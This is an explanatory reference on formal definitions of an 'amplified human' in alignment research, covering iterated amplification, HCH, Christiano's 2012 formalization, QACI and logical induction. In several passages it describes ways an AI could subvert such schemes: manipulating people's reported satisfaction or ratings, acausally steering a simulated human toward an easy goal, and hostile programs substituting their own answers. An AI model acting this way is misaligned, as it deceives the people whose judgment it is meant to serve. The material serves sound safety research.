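# Formal definitions of an amplified human: self-consultation, logical induction and their limits

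## What an amplified human is and what a definition must provide

An amplified human is an idealized reasoner that gives the answers a particular person would reach after far more thought than anyone has time for. The idea is used in research on AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that do what people want. Some alignment proposals use the amplified human's answers to determine what the person "really" believes or wants, so they need an exact definition of an amplified human. Researchers have offered several definitions, but all have gaps.

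Suppose a city official must choose between two designs for a public transit system, one of them drawn up by an AI. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses this choice to illustrate the difficulty. The official's own impression may be far from the best judgment available, and evidence on how the system turns out takes about ten years to arrive. A quick substitute, such as users' reported satisfaction, creates another problem, because an AI that pushes hard on reported satisfaction may learn to manipulate the people who report it. The official would like to have the verdict he or she would reach after studying every route, cost and risk at leisure.

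The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of move indirect normativity. One specifies a goal by naming a process whose output counts as the goal, instead of writing down the goal itself. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an essay on a website of technical explanations, defines the utility U(w) of a possible world w as how good the writer would judge w to be at the end of an idealized reflection. This definition depends almost entirely on what "idealized reflection" means. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made an early attempt to replace the phrase with something exact. His *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) offered what he believed was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if a machine pursued it without restriction. He did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

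### What more thinking can change

Thinking longer can reduce logical uncertainty but not empirical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with an observer who knows a computer's program but is unsure of its output. If the input depends on a coin toss the observer did not see, the uncertainty is empirical, and only looking at the coin will remove it. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, and the observer has not worked that out, the uncertainty is logical, because the observer already has every fact that determines the answer and can find it by thinking alone.

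Ordinary probability theory does not allow the second kind. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose φ is true. Then "1+1=2 implies φ" is also true, because an implication between two true statements is true. The laws of probability require Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) whenever A implies B. A reasoner who obeyed those laws perfectly would therefore have to be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2, although a sensible person who had not done the calculation would give φ about one chance in ten.

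Amplification mostly concerns logical uncertainty. An amplified version of the transit official has the same passenger data but has thought through what the data imply. Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, another essay by Christiano, accepts this limit and argues that it matters little. A person's considered view on the exact weight of Mars will be wrong if the person lacks the measurements. But the considered answer to what a machine should do next can be to run an experiment, and that answer is right however one defines considered judgment. It is much less clear whether thought alone can also resolve a person's doubts about what is good or worth wanting.

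### Iterated amplification

Christiano's best-known scheme for getting such answers in practice is iterated amplification. A human works with copies of an AI assistant, and training then produces a new assistant that imitates the human and the copies working together. Both steps then repeat with the new assistant.

One round can be very small. In an example from *Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2019), a person asks an assistant whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, and the assistant does not know. The person has twenty seconds (a realistic version might allow eight hours) and uses them to ask easier questions. Asked how solubility is measured, the assistant replies that it is the amount of a substance that dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams) and how much sugar (two kilograms), and concludes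 that sugar is about six times more soluble. Together they have answered a question that the assistant could not answer alone.

The training step then uses the original question and the final answer as an example to train a new assistant to produce the answer directly from the question. In the next round, the person can ask a question in which comparing two solubilities is only one part. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) states the scheme most compactly. Amp(M) is the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M, and the scheme repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M).

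The version that Christiano and colleagues built adds a second model, H′, because human time is scarce. Over a number of sessions, they record which subquestions the human expert H asks and what H concludes from the replies, and H′ learns to predict those decisions. H′ then works with the assistant X in H's place to produce a much larger set of questions and answers, on which X trains. All of these steps run in parallel. At the start X answers at random and is no help, but H can handle some questions unaided, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then use them to do slightly better, and X learns from the improved answers. Throughout, the combined system stays modestly better than X alone, and X keeps learning to match it.

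In iterated amplification, nothing outside the process scores the answers. OpenAI compares the method to expert iteration, the technique behind the Go program AlphaGo Zero. The rules of Go determine who won, so training strengthens a signal that already exists. Iterated amplification has to build its signal as it goes, and the only standard for a good answer is how the human splits a question and weighs the replies. That weighing involves values as well as facts. Someone comparing two transit designs must decide which risks are acceptable and how much a present cost should count against a later one. We should therefore expect the outcome to reflect the particular human, H. According to Christiano and colleagues, if all goes well, the final assistant approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H, so the scheme's intended limit is an idealized human.

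The experiments in the 2018 paper address only part of this. The tasks were five algorithmic puzzles, such as applying a permutation of 64 items k times, which can be split into applying it k/2 times and then k/2 times again. On all five, training by amplification was only modestly slower than training on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the source of decompositions, compared with tens of millions of correct examples for direct training. However, that source was a hand-written program instead of a human. The results are good evidence that training stays stable while its target keeps moving, but, as the authors point out, they provide no evidence on whether people can split up the questions they care about. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano judged the problem less tractable than the others he had outlined and better suited to philosophically minded researchers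 than to machine learning specialists.

### Definition and procedure

Iterated amplification is a procedure that someone could carry out well or badly, while the limit it aims at is a definition. Christiano builds this limit from H, the input-output behaviour of a human with all the usual tools. The first amplification is H working without an assistant. The second is H with access to the first, so it is a somewhat larger computation that still calls only H. Every later stage has the same form and takes exponentially more computation. Under some simple assumptions, the sequence converges to a limit, which Christiano calls Ω. No computer could calculate Ω, but its description in terms of H is short.

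*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a critical essay on Christiano's 2012 proposal, offers a comparison from arithmetic. Let n be the number of primes less than 2^(2^100). This defines n exactly, though nobody will ever count up to it. One can still know a good deal about n. The prime number theorem implies that roughly one number in 9 × 10^29 below that bound is prime. Similarly, the hope is that an AI could form sound estimates of an amplified human's answers without carrying out the process that defines them.

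Engineers can compare their approximations with a definition that nobody can run, and theorists can use it to look for limits in advance. If even Ω could not do some task, no number of rounds of the corresponding procedure will produce a system that can. Prediction theory already uses an uncomputable ideal in this way, the universal semimeasure, which predicts as well as any computable predictor up to a constant amount of error. Garrabrant and colleagues take it as a formal model of predicting well and ask how closely a limited reasoner can match it.

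Infeasibility can count against a definition when nothing computable even approaches the ideal it describes, and Garrabrant and colleagues reject one earlier method of assigning probabilities to logical claims on that ground. An approximation can also fail without any fault in the definition, as Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment* shows. Christiano first defines a person's considered judgment and then tries to approximate it with a powerful predictor, which learns from the person's answers to randomly generated questions. Because nearly all random strings are gibberish, the predictor could be right on 99.999% of them and wrong on every question that anyone would want to ask. He fixes this by drawing the training questions from the same distribution as the questions the system has to answer, without changing the definition of considered judgment.

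### The open problem

At the end of the essay *Relating HCH and Logical Induction*, Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, says he wants a way to use information about a human to define an amplified human. He wants the method to do more than simulate the same human thinking for longer.

That last condition rules out the most obvious answer, which is to simulate the person thinking for a thousand subjective years. The simulation does produce something the person would come to think, but it gives no reason why the later thoughts should be better than the earlier ones. If the simulated person becomes obsessed with something, the definition returns the obsession. Demski's model of a better answer is logical induction, a mathematical theory of how a reasoner's probabilities should improve as it thinks, with proofs that they do improve in certain respects. But those proofs concern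 a reasoner with a specified mathematical form. When he wrote the essay, Demski did not know how to define a particular human's amplification within the theory.

Much of the difficulty lies in what one has to know about the person. Iterated amplification needs only black-box access, which means being able to ask someone questions and read the answers without seeing how the person arrives at them. Since a real person will answer only a limited number of questions, the "box" in practice is a predictor such as H′, trained on the person's answers. Running someone's beliefs forward, as in logical induction, requires more, because one must first establish what the beliefs are, and that may not be possible from answers alone. For example, a person who replies "I don't know" to the question about pi may or may not assign about a 10% probability to the digit being a 7.

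The proposals differ here. Christiano's 2012 formalization specifies a model of one human brain and an environment in which it deliberates for a very long time. HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a human who answers questions with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that human would with the same machine. Logical induction starts from a standard of rational belief under which no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits against the reasoner's probabilities. Bounded oracle induction, a variant of logical induction, adds self-consultation like that in HCH. The remaining approach would read a person's beliefs and goals out of the brain and then idealize them.

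### Five tests

These proposals come from different traditions, and their authors seldom judge them by the same standard. Every later section uses the following five questions, which are this reference's own way of organizing the discussion.

1. What information about the person does the definition require? Black-box access lies at one end of the range and a complete model of the brain at the other. A definition that asks for more is harder to apply to anyone, but it has more to work with.

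2. Does the definition pick out one agent? In the comments under Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, he grants that a whole class of solutions can satisfy the definition of HCH when questions are able to lead back to themselves. Some solutions are bad ones. The Arbital essay on considered judgment imagines an answer V that works like a virus: anyone who reads V while working on a question responds with V. If every copy of the person returns V, the copies all agree and the definition holds.

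3. Does the result still depend on this person's beliefs and values? A method that turned every input into the same flawless reasoner might be useful, but it would not be an amplification of anybody.

4. Is the result more capable than the person? More consultation does not guarantee it. Arbital has the case of a four-year-old whose considered judgment on political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, however many copies of the child took part. Christiano thinks adults with a few days per question are probably past some threshold here, since they know to ask how they should approach a question. That is a conjecture about people, and no definition can make it true.

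5. Does the person have reason to trust the result? Its answers will often be ones that the person cannot check, so the grounds for trust have to come from somewhere else, such as a theorem about the process or the person's own approval of each step in it.

A proposal can do well on one of these at the expense of another. Christiano sees such a tension in HCH, where a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to keep reflecting that human's interests. He leaves open whether a prudent person could achieve both capability and alignment.

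## Defining the agent by a long simulated deliberation

Simulating a person deliberating for a long time assumes very little about how people think, so it is the baseline that any replacement has to beat. Christiano's 2012 formalization is the standard version. Demski wanted a better method than simulating the same person for longer.

### From brain data to a goal

The construction starts with high-resolution data about a real person, including the brain's inputs and its responses. The data cover only the situations that arose during the recording. To get something that can respond to new situations, Christiano takes the simplest system that would match the data, according to *Superintelligence 21*, a reading guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

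"Simplest" here means shortest as a computer program. If the record pairs inputs x₁, …, xₙ with outputs y₁, …, yₙ, the model is the shortest program h that returns each yᵢ when given the inputs up to xᵢ. A softer version keeps every program that fits and weights a program of ℓ bits by 2^(−ℓ), so one that is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. The universal semimeasure from the previous section uses the same weighting. The hope is that the shortest program reproducing a long enough record works the way the person's brain does, and will therefore also act like the person on inputs outside the record.

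The model is then in a virtual environment with a very powerful computer, and it can copy itself. It may have centuries of subjective time. Copies can divide up a problem or argue with each other, and one could live for a while in another social position and report back.

Summaries usually describe the result as a utility function, but in the 2012 discussion of the proposal on the forum LessWrong, the process outputs a single number that the AI tries to make large. The process is a program without inputs, so its output is fixed. The number can still depend on the AI's behaviour, because the simulated people can use their computer to work out what the AI does in the real world and grade it before they settle on a number. This way, nobody has to decide in advance whether a utility function should rank worlds, histories or actions.

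### Why it needs no theory of belief

The definition models the person as a mechanism that turns inputs into outputs. Its outputs may contradict each other, and it need not assign a probability to anything. Because the definition doesn't refer to what the person believes, it avoids the problem of first establishing what those beliefs are.

Christiano defended this feature in a later exchange with a researcher who hoped to infer a utility function from behaviour. He gave the example of a committee. Almost no committee has reached an efficient compromise among its members, so its past decisions are a poor guide to the compromise it would reach. He saw no way to recover that compromise except to infer how the committee would deliberate and then run the deliberation. His own approach does this explicitly and requires only predictions of what people will do as they reflect.

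The baseline can also incorporate rival approaches. If a logical inductor reasons better than a human, a simulated human with a huge computer can discover this and build one. In the discussion of *An argument against indirect normativity*, a LessWrong post, one participant extends the point to flaws in the plan, arguing that the simulated researchers could notice any problem that we can notice now. This answers many objections, but it does not help if something warps the researchers' judgment before they notice it, or if the fault lies in the set-up and they cannot fix it from inside the simulation.

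### Whether an AI could use so remote a definition

No physical computer could run the program. Early readers worried that an AI would try anyway and turn everything within reach into computing hardware. The reply was that an AI can estimate the output without running the program, as it can with the count of primes. A human reader can already do this to some extent, by recognizing that the definition describes a person thinking and guessing some of what that person would approve of. The hope was that an AI as intelligent as that reader would recognize this too, and would learn more by watching real people or asking them.

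One gap in this account, raised in the same discussion, is that the AI observes physical humans while its goal refers to a mathematical object. To connect the two, it apparently has to assume that its surroundings are drawn from a universal distribution over programs. An AI that assumes this might also conclude that it is living in a simulation and start reasoning about the motives of whoever runs the simulation.

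The researcher who debated the committee example with Christiano raised a different objection about computational complexity. To the AI, the deliberation is an arbitrary program with an enormous running time and no known structure that a learning algorithm could exploit. Christiano agreed that no known technique could implement a goal defined so abstractly. This objection doesn't invalidate the definition, but it means an engineer could do very little with it.

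### Influence from the AI outside

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on decision theory, raised a worry that once seemed to him a strong argument against indirect normativity in general. The AI has an incentive to get the hypothetical human to output something easy to maximize. That human is likely to think about the AI, so the AI's choice of policy can affect the human's conclusions even though no signal passes between them. Decision theorists call this acausal control. For instance, the AI could adopt a policy that makes an easy goal look like the human's best option.

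The reply was that the program takes no input from the AI, and the people inside can keep the AI out by refusing to simulate it. This works in the early stages but not throughout. The final number has to depend on what the AI does, so at some point the deliberators must reason about the AI in detail. Christiano's defenders expect them to wait until they know how to do so safely, which means the protection depends on the deliberators judging correctly when they are ready.

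*An argument against indirect normativity* reports a further objection, which Christiano agreed was serious. It omits the details because they involved blackmail by hypothetical agents, a subject the forum restricted at the time. Among the replies that discuss blackmail in general, one argues that it threatens any AI that reasons about other agents' decisions in a certain way, however its goal is specified. Another recommends that the deliberators avoid all bargaining until they understand it, which again relies on their good sense.

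### Drift and convergence

A simulated person could also go wrong without any outside influence. People have learned to trust human judgment only under conditions very different from centuries in a virtual room, and copies of one mind may all share the same fixation. The same doubt would apply to a real person who lived for 10,000 years. If experience shapes values deeply enough, the person who finishes the deliberation may be, for practical purposes, different from the one who began it.

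*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that the technical choices in modeling a person conceal moral ones. Hunger makes the author less charitable and a worse thinker, which is a reason to leave it out of the model. But the capacity to suffer seems to be part of what makes people care about the suffering of others, so there is also a reason to keep hunger in. The surroundings matter too, since the author thinks best on a walk or lying face down on a couch. Over hundreds of subjective years, any of these choices might change the result. The argument is strongest against a model that engineers simplify by hand. Under Christiano's rule, the data determine the model, but someone still has to design the room in the simulation.

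Somebody must also decide when the deliberation ends. Christiano proposes letting it run until one expects it to have converged adequately. The essay argues that this replaces the question of what is right and wrong, which people have worked on for thousands of years, with the question of how long to run a simulation, about which nobody has useful intuitions. It grants that the simulated person's moral views may stabilize, but suggests that this could depend on details such as whether the environment includes periodic stressful events.

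A stable answer could still be wrong, since an obsession can be very stable. The essay compares the search for a utility function to a walk across hills. The right answer, U, may be a beacon that every traveller eventually sees, or the traveller may settle on a lower hill, U′. An AI that optimized U′ hard could produce a world very unlike the one that ranks highest under U, even if the two functions are close in ordinary cases. One could let the simulated person choose when to stop, but that person may already have drifted by then.

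### Whether the data pick out the person

A small error in a brain model could make it produce nonsense. Christiano thinks this fragility helps, because a model with an error soon makes predictions that conflict with the recorded data, and observers can then rule it out.

The greater danger is that a program could fit every observation without being a model of the person. Christiano examined this danger in *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011), a few months before publishing the formalization. If the universe is deterministic and its laws have a short description, the shortest program that reproduces someone's recorded behaviour may be one that describes the whole universe and points to the place where the recording happened. That program contains the person, but it does not isolate a mind that one could move into a virtual room.

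In a worse case, another agent with far more computing power could simulate the recording experiment and learn what the person will say. If the shortest program that fits the data works by simulating this agent, the agent can reproduce the record perfectly and then substitute its own answers once the deliberation begins. More data would not expose the substitution, because the agent can reproduce those data too. Changing the measure of simplicity may remove some of these problems, but Christiano's post offers no general solution.

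This is the most damaging objection because the deliberators cannot fix the problem. If the rule selects the wrong program, the simulated deliberation does not include the person whose wisdom was supposed to correct mistakes.

### Delegation from one day to the next

Christiano returned to the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows. Its section "Indirect normativity: defining a utility function" replaces the long stay in a virtual room with a chain of delegation. A person living an ordinary life, protected by an AI, considers slightly later versions of themselves in various possible futures and chooses which of them to trust to judge how good an outcome is. The chosen person does the same, and so on down the chain. The view of the last person, H_limit, determines how good the outcome is.

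Christiano gave two reasons for changing the construction. The main one was that an AI might become able to acquire power without being able to reason about the 2012 definition. A lesser concern was that hypothetical humans very unlike real ones might reach bad conclusions, or simply different ones. The new version relies on questions that a dangerous AI should find easy. Some are simple predictions about people, and the others are predictions about the future that any AI would need in order to seek power. Ideally, nobody in the chain could tell that they were helping to define the goal.

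The same exchange raised two difficulties. First, a long chain might lead to a person in a strange and improbable future that the AI has no reason to know much about. Christiano proposed delegating only to people very similar to those who will actually exist. Second, H_limit has their own life and is not thinking about the original person's problem. Putting a copy of H_limit in a virtual room to consider that problem would bring back the 2012 set-up.

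Christiano would therefore prefer to ask each person only what they want to happen next. If the AI in that future cannot deliver it, the procedure counts that future as bad and considers another. He doubted that the strong form of this could work, because someone in the chain may grow wiser and see that the AI did something wrong years ago. That person has a motive to keep quiet, since reporting the mistake would steer the AI towards a different past in which they would never exist.

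The reformulation deals well with isolation and strange surroundings, but it needs an AI that answers questions truthfully. Getting an AI to do that is the unsolved problem addressed in the same report as the reformulation.

### The question-answer counterfactual interval

A later variant, the *question-answer counterfactual interval* (QACI), avoids modelling the brain. Tamsin Leake, co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, a European non-profit that studies the theory of agents, developed it. *The QACI alignment plan*, an index of the posts about QACI, lists it as a way to implement a long reflection.

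The idea is to identify a computer file instead of a mind. A person receives a question stored as a string of bits and some time later saves an answer. The definition asks what the answer would have been if the file had held different bits. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, turn this into mathematics as follows:

1. Consider every possible computable universe, giving more weight to simpler ones.
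2. In each universe, search for the original question with pairs of programs. One program separates the file from the rest of the world, and the other puts a file back. Simple, fast pairs count for more.
3. Replace the question with another of the same length, let the universe run on, and find the answer in its future by means of a long identifying signature.
4. Read the answer as a formula that assigns a score to each action open to the AI. Combine the scores across all the universes and locations, and have the AI look for an action with a high total.

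The first replacement question might be a request for a good scoring of actions. The definition can include further questions, which combine many short intervals into a long reflection, so no one has to produce the scoring in a single sitting. Each interval takes place in the ordinary world with an ordinary person, which removes much of the worry about someone spending centuries in a virtual room. Errors could still accumulate from one interval to the next.

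Matching data is a problem here too, because someone elsewhere in the space of universes could create a copy of the question file to capture the search. Leake and Persson therefore favour the matching moments closest in time to certain reference data, which might include the AI's own code and a copy of Wikipedia. The function that generates the signatures must also require too much computation for the AI to evaluate by any trick, but still be feasible for its builders. They suggest that it might require a quantum computer while the AI has only classical ones. The formalization assumes these demanding conditions without proof.

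A reader of *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* (2023) objected that morality rests on fuzzy recognition, which no simple formula can capture. This objection does not apply to QACI, because its formula locates a person's answers and leaves the moral judgments to that person. Another reader wanted to see the method work on easier problems first. A member of the project replied that QACI now scores actions instead of whole worlds, so a weaker system could at least produce written advice.

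At its founding in 2023, Orthogonal called QACI its foremost agenda and expected significant progress within months to years. QACI is still only a written specification. Leake, who posts on LessWrong as carado, has not published a newer version of the formalization there. In a later post, Leake calls malign priors, the problem of hostile programs that fit the data, a strong crux of designing a goal for an AI.

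### The five tests applied

The 2012 definition requires a great deal of information about the person but doesn't require understanding that information. QACI requires much less, only a file and someone to answer it, though it has to describe the physical world around them. The 2021 version depends on the AI being truthful.

Once the model is in place, the 2012 proposal avoids the multiple solutions that are a problem for HCH, because a deterministic program that takes no input and halts has exactly one output. It is still uncertain which program the data select.

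The result depends on the person at the start. A member of the QACI project said that if the people in the interval wanted to fill the universe with diamonds, the method would aim to do that. It is less clear whether the starting values still matter after centuries, since a deliberator may hand the work to a successor that shares none of them.

A competent adult given extra time, copies of themselves and computing power could plausibly become more capable. But as with the four-year-old's considered judgment, nobody has proved how competent the person must be to begin with.

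People have some reason to trust the opinion they will hold after sleeping on a question. The 2012 definition extends that reasoning from one night to centuries of deliberation. Delegation keeps each step short enough for the person taking it to judge, but a long series of acceptable steps can still lead to a result the first person would have rejected.

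## A human who consults copies of himself or herself

One person deliberating for centuries may drift into views that nobody should trust. HCH spreads the thinking over many copies of the person, each of whom works for an hour or a day and then stops. The copies exchange only questions and answers. Applying the definition requires knowing only how the person responds to questions within that short time, so black-box access is enough.

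### The equation and the sequence

Write H(Q, M) for the answer that a person H gives to question Q when H can also put questions to a machine M. In this notation, Christiano's definition of HCH is an equation that holds for every question Q:

HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH).

HCH appears on both sides of the equation, so the equation gives a condition that a machine may satisfy but does not show how to build one. Christiano's method for building one is a sequence of amplifications that starts from H, written here as H₀ for the person alone, H₁ for the person with access to H₀, and so on. None of these definitions is circular, because each refers only to the one before it.

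The equation and the sequence agree on a large class of questions. Some questions H answers without asking anything, and any machine that satisfies the equation must give H's own answer to those. Now take a question for which H asks only questions of that simple kind. Every such machine sends H the same replies, so H reaches the same answer whichever machine it is. Repeating this step covers all questions whose subquestions eventually run out, and there Hₙ equals HCH once n is large enough. (The argument assumes that H always reacts in the same way to the same replies. If H's answers vary, the equation has to hold between probabilities of answers.)

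Whether the subquestions run out depends on how H works. In the comments on Christiano's post, Richard_Kennaway asked how the recursion could end, since a perfect copy who receives the same question will do the same thing. If H forwards every question unchanged, so do all the copies, and nobody does any work. Vaniver replied that H can answer easy questions and split harder ones into parts, adding a note of how far the question has already been divided so that copies can notice if they are going in circles. To prove a conjecture, H might ask for proofs of three lemmas that would together be enough. The copy who gets the first lemma may need three smaller ones. Eventually some copies receive lemmas they can prove outright, and they pass the proofs back up. Different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times, which is wasteful but harmless.

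Richard_Kennaway was still unsure what anyone gains, because the result seemed to be the answer H would have reached alone, only faster. Even that would be a success, because the aim is to learn what H would conclude after far more thought. But a tree of short efforts and one long effort can reach different answers.

### 781 hours behind one answer

Suppose each person has one hour and asks five subquestions, and the questions go four levels deep below the person at the top. The number of people involved is

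1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781,

so 781 person-hours lie behind one answer. One person working forty hours a week would need almost twenty weeks to put in the same time.

By then the solo worker knows the subject well, remembers the dead ends, and can notice that a figure from the third week contradicts one from the fifteenth. Each person in the tree spends at most an hour on the problem, which at least leaves no time to develop an obsession. Four-fifths of the hours belong to the 625 people at the bottom, who get no help, and the person at the top learns what the other 780 did only through five answers.

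Christiano and colleagues sketch how the official choosing between two transit designs might divide the work. The official asks which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. The copy considering usefulness asks how each design serves particular groups of riders and how many people will use it. The copy estimating future use then asks for current ridership, corrected for measurement error. To compare costs, one copy estimates the interest on the city's debt and another weighs present costs against distant ones. Copies of the official make all the value judgments, so the answer depends on the official's values at every level of the tree.

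The abstract definition assumes that replies arrive instantly, so waiting uses up none of the hour, but real workers have to wait. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by Ought, a research organization that tested such schemes on people, compares ways to handle this. Stopping the clock while a worker waits gives that worker extra time to think. Passing the task to a fresh worker after each reply keeps the time limit but loses whatever the previous worker had in mind and did not write down. Ought prefers the fresh worker, with notes. It also gives each question a budget of further calls, which the person answering divides among the subquestions. HCH is the limiting case in which the budget is unlimited.

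Messages must also be short enough to read. Nobody could take in a list of a million entries, so a tree that passes all its data in full cannot sort such a list. Ought solves this with pointers, which are labels that stand for blocks of data. A person who receives a pointer can look at the data or pass the pointer on without looking. With pointers, the tree can carry out any computation, because each person can perform one step of a general-purpose computer.

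This kind of universality also has a drawback for an amplified human. If each person only executes one step of a program, the output is the same whoever the people are, and it no longer reflects anyone's judgment. The tree amplifies H only if it uses H's own views on the questions as well as H's ability to follow instructions.

Christiano later described a richer version, strong HCH, in which a copy can send follow-up messages to another copy. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, adds a shared external memory. It also notes that most people use "HCH" to mean weak HCH, the version with only questions and answers, while Christiano usually means strong HCH.

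### Strange solutions

When questions lead back to themselves, some solutions of the equation are strange. The commenter cousin_it gave Christiano two examples. One is an answer that spreads like the virus in the Arbital essay. In the other, HCH is convinced that God exists but that nobody can communicate the proof. A copy who wonders about God consults HCH, reads this answer, and repeats it, trusting it because it apparently comes from the same person after more thought. Every copy acts sensibly on what it reads, and the equation holds, although no copy ever had a reason of its own for the belief. Disbelief could sustain itself in the same way.

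cousin_it also asked whether a practical approximation, which would not simulate a crowd of people, would arrive at the right solution. Christiano answered that if a bad solution exists, somebody has to do the work of ruling it out, and that he would not count on a method to find the good one by itself.

A simple way to rule out such solutions is to fix the depth and use Hₙ in place of HCH. The sequence has no loops, so a belief cannot be its own only support. However, a bad answer can still spread. One of the 625 people at the bottom might ignore the question and reply with an urgent, persuasive and false message for the person at the top. Whoever reads it must decide whether to pass it on. A large tree may produce many such messages, and the most persuasive ones, which may not be the most accurate, travel furthest. This can happen even if everyone in the tree means well.

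Loops can also be useful. One of the five puzzles in the 2018 experiments was to find shortest routes in a network of 64 points joined by 128 one-way links. Christiano and colleagues used a hand-written procedure in place of a person. To find the first step from x to y, the procedure asks the assistant that same question, then gets an alternative by either asking again or picking a random neighbour of x. It discards any suggestion that has no direct link from x, and if both remain, it keeps the one that seems closer to y. A wrong answer does not sustain itself, because a random neighbour eventually beats it. The assistant learned the task. The procedure works because it can check each suggestion against the network, but the copy who wonders about God has nothing comparable to check against.

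### Putting a machine in place of the copies

Nobody can make perfect copies of a person, so Christiano defines three versions that one could build:

- HCHᴾ uses a prediction algorithm P. Its answer is P's prediction of what the human would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
- max-HCHᴬ uses a reinforcement learning algorithm A, which learns to produce outputs that earn high scores. Its answer is the output that A finds when it tries to maximize the rating of a human who can consult max-HCHᴬ.
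- HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ uses a betting market. Its answer is the market's prediction of what a human will say after consulting HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ.

HCHᴾ differs from P's prediction of HCH. Christiano expects HCHᴾ to be less accurate as a prediction but easier to implement. As in iterated amplification, it can learn from a real person working with the current version of the machine, whereas nobody can record an answer from HCH itself. In an earlier version of his text, Christiano makes the same point about the reinforcement learner, A. Having A maximize the score that the ideal HCH would give seems much more likely to produce good actions, but nobody can supply those scores as feedback.

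Rafael Harth, commenting on the later version, describes HCHᴾ as the limit of a series of stages. Stage zero is P's learned prediction of the human alone, and each later stage adds another round of training. Reaching the limit would take infinitely many rounds, so engineers can also only approximate HCHᴾ in the strict sense.

None of these systems can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market it uses. Christiano did not know whether they would be as capable, but his intuition was that max-HCHᴬ probably can match its learner, while the predictor and market versions probably can't. The likely reason is that a predictor is rewarded only for saying what the human would say. If P has learned a pattern in transit accidents that no human would think of, even with help, it has to leave that pattern out of its prediction of the human's answer. A reinforcement learner can propose anything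 that the human will rate highly after seeing it, and recognizing a good idea is often easier than having one. The drawback is the risk of manipulation, discussed earlier in connection with users' reported satisfaction.

### The case for HCH

Christiano called HCH the best way he knew to specify a human's enlightened judgment precisely, though he said it has plenty of problems. The definition takes one line once H is given. Unlike the 2012 formalization, it needs no virtual room and no decision about when to end a centuries-long reflection. Each copy answers a question in an ordinary amount of time, which people already do, so there is some basis for judging whether a particular person does it well.

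According to Zhu's FAQ, even weak HCH can reproduce one human thinking for a long time, because one copy can do some work, write down the result and ask another copy to continue. It can therefore reproduce a team of humans thinking for a long time, then a team of teams, and eventually all the mental work of an economy the size of the United States. The FAQ adds that some tasks that look indivisible can be broken up. For example, making progress on a mathematical problem splits into listing possible approaches and trying each of them, and one can list approaches by looking at features of the problem and recalling where they have come up before.

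The same FAQ uses a calculation to illustrate the power of long reflection. Suppose a person with an IQ of 180 who knows only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years. Suppose also that each step down of 20 IQ points makes a person a hundred times slower. Then someone with an IQ of 120 would need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion. The conclusion assumes that extra time can always make up for lower ability at some finite rate, which a sceptic would deny. Christiano thinks the assumption holds for most humans but not for chimpanzees.

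In one thread, cousin_it asked Christiano what a tree of ten levels could achieve if each person had one day and could put ten questions to the next level. Such a tree contains 1,111,111,111 person-days, or about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that it might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, but said it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it pointed out that a day is too short to become fluent in calculus and asked what a typical person in the tree would be doing, but the thread contains no reply.

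### A person who never learns

H in the equation is a fixed person. Every copy starts the hour with the same education, and whatever a copy learns is lost when the hour ends unless it fits into the answer. The solo worker with 781 hours could spend the first 200 on a calculus course, but a copy in the tree who needs calculus has to learn it from a reply before the hour is up.

In a FAQ, Zhu asks how the HCH of someone who doesn't know calculus would design a rocket, and concludes that this would be difficult for weak HCH. With strong HCH, the knowledge could accumulate in the shared memory, and the individual humans would work on it like ants in a colony, none of which understands the whole. Zhu was still unsure how this would work in detail. If it did, the important knowledge would be in the memory and the rules for using it, and it would be less obvious that the result still reflected H's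 judgment.

Skills that people cannot put into words are harder still. In principle, the copies can play Go by working through the possible continuations of a game one by one, and they can recognize images by referring to visible features. For translation, the FAQ reports Christiano's view that at some point the copies may have to rely on a statistical regularity they cannot explain, such as one phrase usually corresponding to another.

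Zhu's post *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* develops this point with the example of Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician famous for results that came to him in sudden flashes. In one story, a friend read him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as the numbers to its right, and the task is to find n and x. Ramanujan answered at once with a continued fraction that covered every street with this property. Asked how he did it, he said he had known as soon as he heard the problem that the answer was a continued fraction, and had then asked himself which one.

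A tree of ordinary people could solve the puzzle. The two sums are equal when x² = n(n+1)/2, so they need to find an n that makes n(n+1)/2 a perfect square. There are 451 candidates, fewer than the 625 people on the bottom level of the earlier example, so each candidate can go to a different person. The person who gets 288 finds that 288 × 289/2 = 41,616 = 204², so the answer is house 204 on a street of 288.

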